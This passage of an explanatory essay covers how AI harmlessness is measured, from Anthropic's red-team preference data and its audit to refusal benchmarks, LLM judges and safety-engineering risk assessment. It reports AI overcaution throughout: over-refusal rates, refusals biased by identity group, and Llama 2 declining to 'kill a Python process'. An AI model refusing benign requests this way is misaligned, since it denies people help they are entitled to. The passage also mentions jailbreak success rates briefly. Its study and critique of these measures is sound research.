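To turn the workers' choices into a number, Bai and colleagues trained a *preference model*, a language model that reads a conversation and returns a score, r, for the latest reply. A higher score means a better reply. For the red-team conversations, the reply that the worker did *not* choose counts as the better one. If A and B are two replies to the same message, the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer A is

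P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

where σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the workers' choices.

Suppose a user asks how to break into a car. Reply A explains half of the method and scores 1, while reply B explains all of it and scores −1. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that workers will find A less harmful with a probability of σ(2), or about 0.88. Adding 10 to both scores, or subtracting 10 from both, leaves the difference and the probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't establish the score at which a reply becomes harmless, and reply A still helps someone steal a car even though it is less harmful than reply B.

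The same problem arises between conversations. A polite refusal and a mild insult in reply to another message could also score 1 and −1. Workers compared only replies to the same message, so their choices don't show whether the refusal that scored 1 is as harmful as the half-explained burglary that scored 1. Bai and colleagues made the general point that such scores "are not directly meaningful", and in a test for gender bias they looked only at differences between scores.

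In practice the scores carry some information about absolute harm, because one network produces them all and may learn features that harmful replies share. When Bai and colleagues ran their preference model on an outside dataset in which people had labelled each reply as harmful or not, the harmful replies scored significantly lower. The scores can also support sound comparisons between models. Ganguli and colleagues took the lowest score in each conversation and averaged these for each model. Because they assigned attackers to models at random, differences between topics should roughly even out. Such a result can show that one model is less harmful than another, but not what share of either model's replies are harmful, which someone deciding whether to release a model would want to know.

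The scoring also affected how the models behaved. Bai and colleagues found that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on a red-team prompt, and a model can learn to reply that way just by recognising harmful requests. Some early versions recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator" model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. But because workers always continued from the worse reply, the data contained few examples of handling a conversation well once it was going wrong. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

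### What an audit of the data found

Many developers used the data anyway. By the time *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited Anthropic's dataset, more than 1,000 papers had cited the work behind it and developers had trained more than 200 models on it. The audit examined what the data contained and what a model would learn from them.

Chehbouni and colleagues first used a clustering algorithm to group the red-team prompts into ten topics, which they named racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and irrelevant. The irrelevant group included questions that were very unlikely to provoke anything harmful, such as whether time flows only forward. Another worker asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about bestiality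 and violent crime. The dataset has no severity labels, so comparisons about soup and murder count equally.

They then read the replies that the dataset treats as the harmless choice. They worked out categories using 400 conversations, then labelled a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen replies.

- *Acceptable* replies made up 11.8%. The assistant declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
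- *Unhelpful* replies made up 44.5%. The assistant did no harm because it failed to function. It produced nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it.
- *Harmful* replies made up 43.7%. The assistant answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority, and the reply won only because the alternative was worse.

Harmful replies outnumbered those in which the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained the harm by nearly four to one. The formula allows this because a worker who sees two harmful replies must still mark one as worse, and the other enters the dataset as the preferred reply. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an illusion of choice.

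The figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers did the labelling themselves and read each conversation only once, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed. The data may still be useful for training, since a choice between two bad replies gives some information about which is better, and crowdworkers judged Anthropic's trained models much less harmful than the earlier ones. The audit is a much stronger argument against treating the chosen replies as examples of harmless behaviour.

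The larger criticism is of what the title calls the "safety bundle". Earlier research had separate methods for toxicity, social bias and leaks of private information, but the new approach put all of them under "harmlessness" and trained on them together. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that these problems need different remedies and different expertise, and that mistakes in handling them have different consequences. For example, refusing every request that contains the word "killing" is at worst annoying, while refusing requests that mention Muslims treats a group of people as a hazard.

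To see whether the data could teach a model to do this, they trained three small, older models that had no extensive safety training. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness conversations, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that excluded every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested each version on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that look similar, and took 25 replies to each prompt. The table gives the share of safe and unsafe requests that each version refused.

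| Base model | Helpful only (safe / unsafe) | Full dataset (safe / unsafe) | Filtered (safe / unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset made every model refuse far more unsafe requests, as intended, but the models also refused a sixth to a third of safe requests. Declining a benign request because it looks harmful is called *over-refusal*. Its rate varied with the group a question mentioned. Among safe questions about discrimination, the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those about the young and 20% of those about older people. In the dataset, terms such as "Muslim" and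 "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness conversations, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpfulness ones.

The filtered version is weaker evidence. Two of the three models refused fewer safe requests after filtering, as one would expect if they had learned to associate identity terms with harm. But all three also refused fewer unsafe requests, so part of the change could be a general drop in refusals after training on less red-team data. These models are also very small by current standards, and a more capable model might learn something less crude from the same comparisons.

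Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work. Half of them presented safety as requiring some loss of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues expected a real tension between the two, but they attributed part of what they saw to how they had collected their data. The surveyed papers mostly left out that qualification.

### From comparing replies to counting refusals

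The audit's own experiment shows how the measure of harmlessness had changed by 2024. Chehbouni and colleagues measured a model's harmlessness by how often it refused unsafe requests, rather than by comparing two replies. They counted refusals with a string match on phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a model that answered "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking" would have passed. They noticed this problem themselves. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of the replies from the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset, against 0.1% from the version trained only to be helpful, and many of these replies were just unhelpful.

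A *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model declines, has advantages over a preference score. It has a zero point, means the same thing for every model, and is easy to compute. For requests that nobody should answer, such as one for a working nerve-agent recipe, refusal is the right reply and counting refusals is a fair test.

The change also put someone else in charge of deciding what is harmful. Workers judged the reply in Anthropic's data, but in a refusal test the benchmark's makers judge the *request* when they include it, after which the content of the answer hardly matters. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 60, answers 35 harmlessly, for example by correcting a false premise or giving only general safety information, and gives real help with 5. Its 60% refusal rate suggests that it failed 40 times, but if harmfulness is a property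 of the response, it failed 5 times.

A model can also score well on refusal rate by refusing everything, so researchers built tests that check whether models refuse safe requests. XSTest contains safe requests with alarming words, and OR-Bench contains a much larger set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. A typical example is "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, replied that it could not help anyone harm a living being, "including a Python process".

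### Grading the answer again

More recent work has gone back to judging what the assistant wrote. OpenAI changed its training in this direction with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its earlier models had learned to classify a request as acceptable or harmful, then answer it fully or refuse it. This works badly for a question such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, which could come from a display technician or from someone building a bomb. The new training method, which OpenAI calls *safe-completions*, penalises replies that break the content policy, more heavily for more serious breaches. Among replies that stay within the policy, it rewards the more useful ones, including refusals that offer a safe alternative. This is close to the "hostage negotiator" that Anthropic wanted in 2022, except that a written policy now defines what counts as harm.

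In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks, including XSTest and OR-Bench. An LLM judge classified each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, which gives separate rates for refusal and unsafe compliance.

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | benign request)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe compliance | harmful request)

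A model can answer a harmful request safely, so the second rate is not necessarily 100% minus the refusal rate. The results for five of the models on OR-Bench show how differently the two rates can vary.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

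Airavata, a model built for Hindi, refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of answering harmful ones unsafely was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that how often a model refuses benign requests is essentially unrelated to how it handles harmful ones. That is a little too strong, because a sample this small is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off could exist. The data do rule out a perfect trade-off, in which a model becomes less harmful exactly to the extent that it refuses more. None of the models is a current flagship, and the tests were all in English.

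Whether a reply counts as harmful also depends on who grades it. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, label the same replies. The judges' over-refusal rates for the models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. They disagreed mostly over borderline replies, such as those that gave partial or indirect help, or opened with a warning and then complied. Some of the low correlation may be a statistical effect, because many of the models had harmful-compliance rates close to zero, where a few disputed replies can change the models' order. But it also makes sense that judges would agree about refusals, because a refusal is easy to recognise, while judging whether an answer is harmful requires a standard for harm.

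The judges' instructions defined unsafe compliance as producing, agreeing with or assisting in "toxic, harmful, or discriminatory content", but gave no threshold for harm. Each judge therefore had to apply whatever threshold it had learned in training, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers had applied their own intuitions.

One of the researchers read 50 of the disputed cases from XSTest and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and with the Qwen judge on 41. Those figures add up to more than 50, which is possible only if many of the disputes were over whether a reply was a refusal or a safe answer and the check treated the two as equivalent. If so, the check provides little evidence about which judge is better at recognising harm. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate of harm. On a benchmark of hateful prompts, one judge rated Llama-3.1-8B's reply harmful in about one of every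 900 attempts, and the other in about one of every 90.

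## What does unsafe mean in safety engineering?

The rate of harmful replies does not settle whether a chatbot is safe to release, even if every judge agrees on which replies are harmful. Safety also depends on who receives the replies, what those people do next and how bad the result could be. Engineers asked such questions about machines for decades before chatbots existed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces safety engineering to around 1950 and the risks of space flight and some military systems.

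In safety engineering, safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. The definition allows some risk. A nuclear plant always has some chance of a radiological spill, but engineers can still call it safe if the risk is low enough.

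*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the guide's related terms. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm. Suppose a pharmacy runs the chatbot that wrote, "Yes, two more tablets should be fine." The hazard is that it can get a dose limit wrong. The hazardous event occurs when it gives that reply to a patient who has already taken the daily maximum. The harm is the damage to her liver. *Severity* is how bad that damage is, *likelihood* is how often it happens, and risk combines the two. According to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), safety engineers have traditionally counted harm to people's health, to property and to the environment.

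### A risk assessment, step by step

An assessment begins with the operating context. Developers of self-driving cars write down the conditions their system can handle, which they call its operational design domain, because a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in the rain. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes the same for AI products. She would have assessors record the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a failure could arise, the protected characteristics it could affect, such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Suppose that the pharmacy's chatbot answers adults who ask about painkillers through a public app, and that it gets 200,000 such questions a year. (All figures for the pharmacy are invented.)

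The assessors then list the hazards. Engineers often use guidewords for this, such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". For the chatbot, these suggest that it might leave out a warning, give advice nobody asked for, state too high a dose or answer about the wrong drug. It might also insult a patient.

Next, they rate how severe each harm would be. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, sorts hazards into four severity categories, which Khlaaf adapts for AI. The table gives shortened versions of her definitions, with an example for each.

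| Severity | Definition | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | A patient dies of an overdose |
| 2 Critical | Manipulation or discrimination that may injure people, or a consequential error for many | A faulty update gives thousands of patients the wrong limit |
| 3 Major | Injury or a consequential error for a few people | A patient needs hospital treatment |
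| 4 Minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm | A patient feels sick for a day |

They also rate likelihood on five levels: A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) and E (improbable). The two ratings together give a cell in a grid. For example, 1C is a catastrophic harm that happens occasionally. For the pharmacy, let "occasional" mean between once a year and once in ten years, "remote" between once in ten and once in 100 years, and "improbable" less than once in 100 years.

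To estimate how often a wrong dose kills someone, the assessors can multiply along the chain of events:

deaths per year = questions × P(wrong reply) × P(it reaches the patient) × P(the patient follows it) × P(death)

Each probability here assumes that the previous step has happened. If the chatbot overstates the limit in one reply in 2,000, every reply reaches the patient, one patient in ten follows the wrong advice and one in 50 of those dies, there will be 200,000 × 1/2,000 × 1 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years. This puts the risk in cell 1C. The hazard also belongs in other cells, because some of the ten patients a year who follow the advice will fall ill and recover.

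The assessors compare each risk with a tolerable level. If the pharmacy and its regulator tolerate a risk of death only when death is improbable, the chatbot is unsafe in this deployment, even though 99.95% of its answers give the correct limit or a lower one.

Engineers first try to eliminate the hazard. The pharmacy could send every question about doses to a member of staff, but that would defeat much of the chatbot's purpose. Otherwise, the pharmacy can make the harm less likely or less severe. A separate program that looks up each dose in an official table might catch 95% of the wrong replies, and a standard message about the symptoms of an overdose might halve the chance of death. Together they would bring the estimate down to 0.005 deaths a year, or one in 200 years, which falls in cell 1E.

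The assessors then repeat the exercise, because a mitigation can fail or introduce new hazards. For example, if the pharmacy used a second copy of the same model to check the doses, the copy might make the same mistakes as the first and miss far more than 5% of the errors. Engineers call this a common mode failure. British safety regulators also expect companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

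When engineers apply this method to AI, the weak part is estimating likelihood. Khlaaf calls estimating failure probabilities for AI systems an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. In one of her examples, she rates the likelihood that a language model produces biased text as "occasional", which there means between one in 1,000 and one in ten. A range that wide can help a team decide what to fix first, but it is a poor basis for declaring a product safe.

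### The same reply in another deployment

Suppose the pharmacy uses the same model to draft replies for its pharmacists, who read each one before sending it. The model makes the same 100 mistakes a year, but the pharmacists catch 98 of them. The table compares this with the public app.

| Deployment | Wrong replies written | Wrong replies that reach patients | Deaths per year | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
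| Public app | 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 1C |
| Public app with dose check and overdose message | 100 | 5 | 0.005 | 1E |
| Drafts that a pharmacist checks | 100 | 2 | 0.004 | 1E |
| The same, once pharmacists catch only 80% | 100 | 20 | 0.04 | 1D |

A test of the model alone would give the same error rate in all four rows, but the risk is tolerable only in the second and third. The sentence about two more tablets would be harmless, and even useful, in a class where pharmacy students practise spotting mistakes.

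The last row matters because people who check a tool that is nearly always right may stop checking carefully. The estimate also depends on the number of users. If the pharmacy handled ten times as many questions with careful pharmacists, the estimate would rise from 0.004 to 0.04 deaths a year and exceed the threshold, even if the model and the care people took stayed the same.

The verdict also depends on how the tolerable level of risk is expressed. Khlaaf and West recall the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people normally accept in daily life. A patient who asks the unprotected public app ten questions a year has a one in 100,000 chance of dying from its advice that year, well within Starr's limit. The app fails only because the pharmacy's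 grid counts deaths among all its patients. Both ways of counting are valid and engineers use both, so someone has to choose between them.

Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies now do both. Their criticism is strongest for general-purpose chatbots, which have no equivalent of a pharmacy regulator and whose developers largely set their own risk thresholds.

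The grid also gives an insult less weight than a fatal dose, which an average violation rate does not. An insult that upsets a patient for an afternoon would be minor, and the pharmacy could reasonably tolerate several a year. On a crisis line for suicidal teenagers, the same insult could belong in the first row.

### When a system does what its makers intended

Khlaaf mainly argues that AI developers confuse a system that works as intended with one that is safe. Many of them equate safety with *alignment*, the aim of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf argues that to an engineer, alignment is a kind of *system requirement*, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety concerns the harm that can follow whether or not the system meets its requirements.

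In her example, a self-driving car might have a system requirement to move into the correct lane for its next turn. It might also have a safety requirement not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve by more than two metres per second squared. A car that cuts in front of a motorcyclist to make its turn meets the first requirement but violates the second.

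A chatbot can cause harm in the same way. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives quick answers without lectures, as the pharmacy wanted. Patients come to trust it and stop reading the leaflet, so they miss a warning about alcohol that they never thought to ask about. Every reply is accurate and polite, so a rater who reads them one at a time might find nothing harmful.

The same limit applies to harmlessness, which Anthropic treated as part of alignment. A high harmlessness score is evidence that the assistant does what its developers wanted on a set of test prompts, but it doesn't replace a search for what could go wrong when people use it.

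Traditional engineers have made the same mistake. McDermid and colleagues write that safety engineers long concentrated on failures and implicitly assumed that a system working as intended was safe. The car industry published a standard on the safety of intended functions in 2022. A developer can also make avoiding harm part of the intended behavior, as Anthropic did. Khlaaf accepts this, but replies that complex systems built with good intentions still produce harms that nobody foresaw, so they need a risk assessment anyway. That seems right, and alignment is still one useful way to reduce risk.

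### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues describe the same divide less combatively. In traditional *downstream safety*, engineers assess a product in its context of use. AI developers mostly practice *upstream safety*, testing a general model for dangerous abilities or harmful output before anyone has built a particular product with it.

They illustrate downstream safety with a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the main safeguards are a limit on the force it can apply and highly reliable control software. In a factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Engineers sometimes try to assess a component without knowing its use. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric car motor, because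 a manufacturer might fit one to each wheel or one to the rear axle, and an assessor has to analyse every arrangement.

A general language model has far more possible uses than a motor. Khlaaf argues that this makes its overall safety impossible to assess, and notes that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

The two communities also expect very different numbers. McDermid and colleagues observe that engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation or better, while tests of AI models show *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeding tens of percent of the time. For comparison, industrial standards rate protective functions by how often they fail when needed. Khlaaf and West give a range of 1% to 10% for the lowest level and 0.001% to 0.01% for the highest.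 A safeguard that fails on 30% of attempts would not reach the lowest. (For software, engineers usually meet these levels through stricter methods of development and checking, because software failures come from flaws in the design and don't occur at random.)

Whether a given jailbreak rate is acceptable depends on the context, so McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that the models are far too dangerous to use. The rate may hardly matter if a successful jailbreak makes a homework helper swear at the student who attacked it, but one success in a thousand attempts could be too many if it makes a hospital's system release medical records.

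Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of how several AI companies use *safety cases*, a term for structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They object that the companies' versions rely on tests of a finished model, whereas aerospace engineers argue from decisions made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues say an aircraft is safe to fly because its designers worked to reduce risk at every stage, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence.

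Still, some work has to be done upstream. A pharmacy can't test whether its supplier's model could help someone make a biological weapon, and McDermid and colleagues point out that a shipping regulator has neither the authority nor the capacity to consider risks outside shipping. Upstream tests can also inform the downstream assessment. In the pharmacy's calculation, the model's developer could supply the error rate of one in 2,000, provided that the test questions resemble the ones patients ask, but the pharmacy has to supply the other probabilities. McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers describe how their models tend to fail, so that companies building products can work out what each kind of failure would mean for them. Nobody has yet established how to do this for general models.

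### Which harms count

This leaves open what counts as a harm. Fearnley and Habli argue that the word "safety" has undergone *concept creep*, which the psychologist Nick Haslam described in 2016 as the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. A concept can expand vertically to include milder cases, or horizontally to include new kinds of cases. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child. It later expanded vertically to include single or unintentional acts, and horizontally to include the behaviour of adults at work.

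Fearnley and Habli start from engineers' concern with health, property and the environment, and find both kinds of creep in discussions of AI. Safety has expanded vertically from death, injury and severe psychological damage to everyday emotional wellbeing. This is one way toxicity becomes a safety matter, and they cite researchers who want safety benchmarks to cover offensive language and hate speech because these may affect mental wellbeing. Safety has also expanded horizontally to systemic injustices, such as biased hiring and the erosion of democracy, and to *existential risks*, such as AI systems that escape human control and cause human extinction.

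Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the expansion is good or bad overall. It encourages companies to look for harms they would otherwise miss and makes them specify which ones they have dealt with, but it has also caused disputes among researchers and could make the term too broad to use. They quote a journalist's comparison with the US agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from physical harm. Few people would expect that agency to handle discrimination and layoffs too.

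Their account depends on the starting point, and they partly acknowledge this by calling the engineering definition only one of several. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, write that for as long as the phrase "AI safety" has existed, people have used it to mean work on catastrophic risks from future systems. If so, two groups used one word for different concerns from the start, which is closer to the jingle fallacy than to an engineering concept gradually expanding to include existential risk.

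Fearnley and Habli also worked on a January 2025 draft that does take a side. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) would expand safety to psychological harms but not to systemic ones. Their case against including systemic harms is mostly practical. Risk assessors need to be able to estimate a harm's causes, likelihood and severity. The erosion of democracy, for example, happens slowly and indirectly, and depends on politics, culture and the economy, so an assessor would have little basis for putting it in any cell of the grid. They would leave such harms to AI ethics, which they consider a broader field than safety.

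Fearnley and colleagues argue that psychological harm is more manageable because clinicians have tools for measuring distress and the law has already begun to recognize it. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, for instance, defines harm as "physical or psychological". They count even passing frustration or sadness as psychological harm. But a system that frustrates people can still be safe, because it counts as unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable.

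They apply this to toxic output with a *bow-tie diagram*, which engineers use to map an unwanted event. The event, here a toxic reply from a chatbot, goes in the middle. Its causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, go on the left with measures to prevent the event, such as more adversarial testing. Its consequences, here major and minor psychological harm, go on the right with measures to limit them, such as a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot. The diagram separates terms that safety scores often merge. The toxic reply is an event, the distress it causes is a harm, and the system is unsafe only if the risk of that distress is unacceptable.

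A single case can fall on both sides of this boundary. A hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants because of their race may cause each of them distress, which would count, and also perpetuate an unjust pattern, which would not. But an assessor could at least ask the applicants about their distress.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety much more broadly, as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, whether the harm is a biased decision or a catastrophe. They reject treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because a branch of engineering would presumably admit only work that uses engineering methods. That would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license powerful models. They also worry that a company could claim to be committed to safety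 while ignoring any research that isn't engineering, including research on autonomous AI agents, which they think have no counterpart in traditional safety engineering.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini see a practical benefit in grouping different harms together. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both are in the training data, so researchers who study one can learn from those who study the other. The argument is good, though part of it succeeds almost by definition. They compare a research community that sets priorities purely by how much harm each project would prevent with communities that add some further restriction, and the first unsurprisingly prevents more harm.

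Their conclusion is also compatible with Guide 51, because it concerns which research belongs to a field, while the guide is for deciding whether a product is safe. Someone could accept their broad definition of the field and still insist that anyone who calls a chatbot safe name its use, the harms considered and the level of risk tolerated.

### Can a model be safe?

If safety depends on context, it may be a mistake to call a model safe or unsafe. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer safety questions by looking at the model alone. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment.

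A phishing email may say only that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to open the attached file. An honest colleague could send the same words. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They would also judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what criminals can already do with other tools.

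One reply is that some dangers do belong to the model. McDermid and colleagues describe a proposal for developers to argue from *inability*, by showing that a model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. For example, a model that can't write a coherent paragraph won't produce convincing phishing emails, whoever uses it. The argument is sound in principle, but it works only for weak models, and current models easily write persuasive emails. McDermid and colleagues also question how strong such an argument can be when nobody fully understands how the models work.

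Another reply is that the model sometimes has more context. A request for an AI agent to research the victims, write the emails and build a fake login page contains far more evidence of phishing than a request for an email about a deadline. Refusing the whole job improves safety by making the attack harder, but it doesn't rule the attack out, because the criminal can split the work into innocent-looking pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore mostly right about phishing. A model's refusals can reduce the risk, but a high refusal rate on requests that openly mention phishing is weak evidence of how much phishing the model will enable.

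Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions even within misuse. Sexual images of children are wrong however they are used, so a model should always refuse to make them. The pair first gave sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, since people lose much less from that than from a ban on generating emails.

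The pharmacy's wrong dose is a malfunction. The patient isn't hiding anything and the error starts in the model, so the model itself matters more here. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude such cases from their argument, and agree that studying models makes sense when people rely too heavily on flawed medical advice. A model that overstates the dose limit in one reply in 20 is worse than one that does so in one in 2,000, and a developer can measure and reduce that rate without knowing about any particular pharmacy.

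Even so, the error rate is only one term in the calculation. The model with one error in 2,000 was unsafe in the public app and safe behind careful pharmacists. If a second model made one error in 20, the same pharmacists would let 200 wrong replies a year through to patients, and the estimate would rise to 0.4 deaths a year. A developer can truthfully say that the first model is safer than the second for answering questions about doses, because it would carry less risk in any deployment if the other steps stayed the same. To call the first model safe, the developer would have to show that its risk is tolerable in every deployment the claim covers.

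## How did the three terms come to be used as one?

In safety engineering, a sentence is not safe or unsafe on its own, because the risk depends on who reads it and what they do next. Yet by 2019 chatbot researchers were calling single sentences "safe", mostly to mean inoffensive. The word later spread to model reports, filters and benchmarks, where it also came to cover crime, bad advice and false statements.

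### "Safe" as the opposite of offensive

An early step was to relabel non-toxic comments as "safe". In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) wanted a classifier that could recognise offensive messages even when people tried to fool it. They began with the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's project, in a version that sorts them into seven classes: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity hate and non-toxic. Following an earlier study, they merged the first six classes into "offensive" and renamed the seventh "safe". About nine in ten comments were labelled safe, although nobody had checked them for anything except abuse, so a polite comment that gave a wrong drug dose would have received the same label.

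Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they found offensive but the classifier would pass as safe. They judged offensiveness by whether a message would be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". The researchers chose this standard, a rule of manners between strangers, to avoid imposing their own definition. After training on three rounds of 1,000 messages, the classifier scored 67.6 out of 100 on such messages, on a measure that combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of offensive messages it catches. A classifier trained on the same number of ordinary insults scored 41.8.

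Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, applied the same idea to what a chatbot writes. They wanted engaging chatbots that "minimize their use of offensive language". Crowdworkers goaded the bots into bad replies and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. In the statistics for the resulting 5,784 conversations, the two classes are named "safe" and "offensive".

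A chatbot had to do little to be safe in this sense. In one of Xu and colleagues' methods, it changes the subject when a message sets off the classifier. When a user describes looking for things to steal in the park, it suggests talking about Cheetos, a snack. Xu and colleagues point out that a chatbot that always changed the subject would be inoffensive but dull, so they also measured how engaging the bots were.

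They also knew that a chatbot can do damage without offending anyone, and they trained a second classifier to steer conversations away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and dating. Unsound medical advice can be dangerous, they write, but such replies are "not unsafe in the same sense of a toxicity classifier". The safety classifier flagged only 9.61% of 1,811 messages from conversations about these topics. The low rate isn't a fault, since most talk about medicine or religion is civil, but it confirms that the "safety" classifier was detecting something other than sensitive topics.

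In a test with 180 hostile conversations, human judges accepted 55.0% of the basic chatbot's replies and 96.6% of the best system's, so the best system failed six times. The researchers ask "How safe is safe enough?" but don't give a figure. An engineer would first want to know what those six replies could lead to and how often real users behave like the crowdworkers in the test.

### Three ways for a chatbot to do harm

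A year later, in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie et al., 2021), two of the same researchers and five others used "safety" much more broadly, to cover three kinds of failure.

- In the *Instigator effect*, the chatbot itself produces harmful content, as Microsoft's Tay did before the company withdrew it in 2016.
- In the *Yea-sayer effect*, it goes along with something harmful that the user has said. "I agree with you!" is a fine sentence, except after a hateful one.
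- In the *Impostor effect*, it gives bad advice where a mistake is dangerous. In one test, a person taking the opioid OxyContin asked Apple's Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that they could drink until then. The people who ran the test judged that this could have killed them.

Dinan and colleagues note that the first kind can depend on the audience (their example is a chatbot that tells a child Santa Claus is dead), while bad advice often does damage that anyone can measure. They call safety "ill-defined". They prefer to think of it as the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats, and they reject the idea that it is an absence of risk. Their view is much closer to the engineers' view than a label on a sentence is.

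The software the researchers released with the paper covered less than their account did. To detect offensive replies, it used a list of bad words, the 2019 safety classifier and, optionally, Perspective. To detect agreement with hateful remarks, it used rough signs such as a positive tone or the absence of a negation. These signs failed on DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit, which often began with "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and then agreed with the insult. The software had no test for dangerous advice because the researchers knew of no open tool that could recognise such situations, and they urged others to build one. Until someone did, a developer could run all the "safety unit tests" without learning anything about the OxyContin question.

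The tools for detecting offensive language also gave different results. The word list caught 7% of the unsafe messages in a sample of 500, Perspective caught 35% and the safety classifier caught 49%. The safety classifier also flagged a chatbot's remark that it preferred whiskey to wine. Dinan and colleagues suspect that this was because the chatbot was discussing alcohol with a stranger who might be under age. If so, the classifier was detecting a vague kind of impropriety that was broader than toxicity but still didn't include bad advice.

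### One toxicity score for every task

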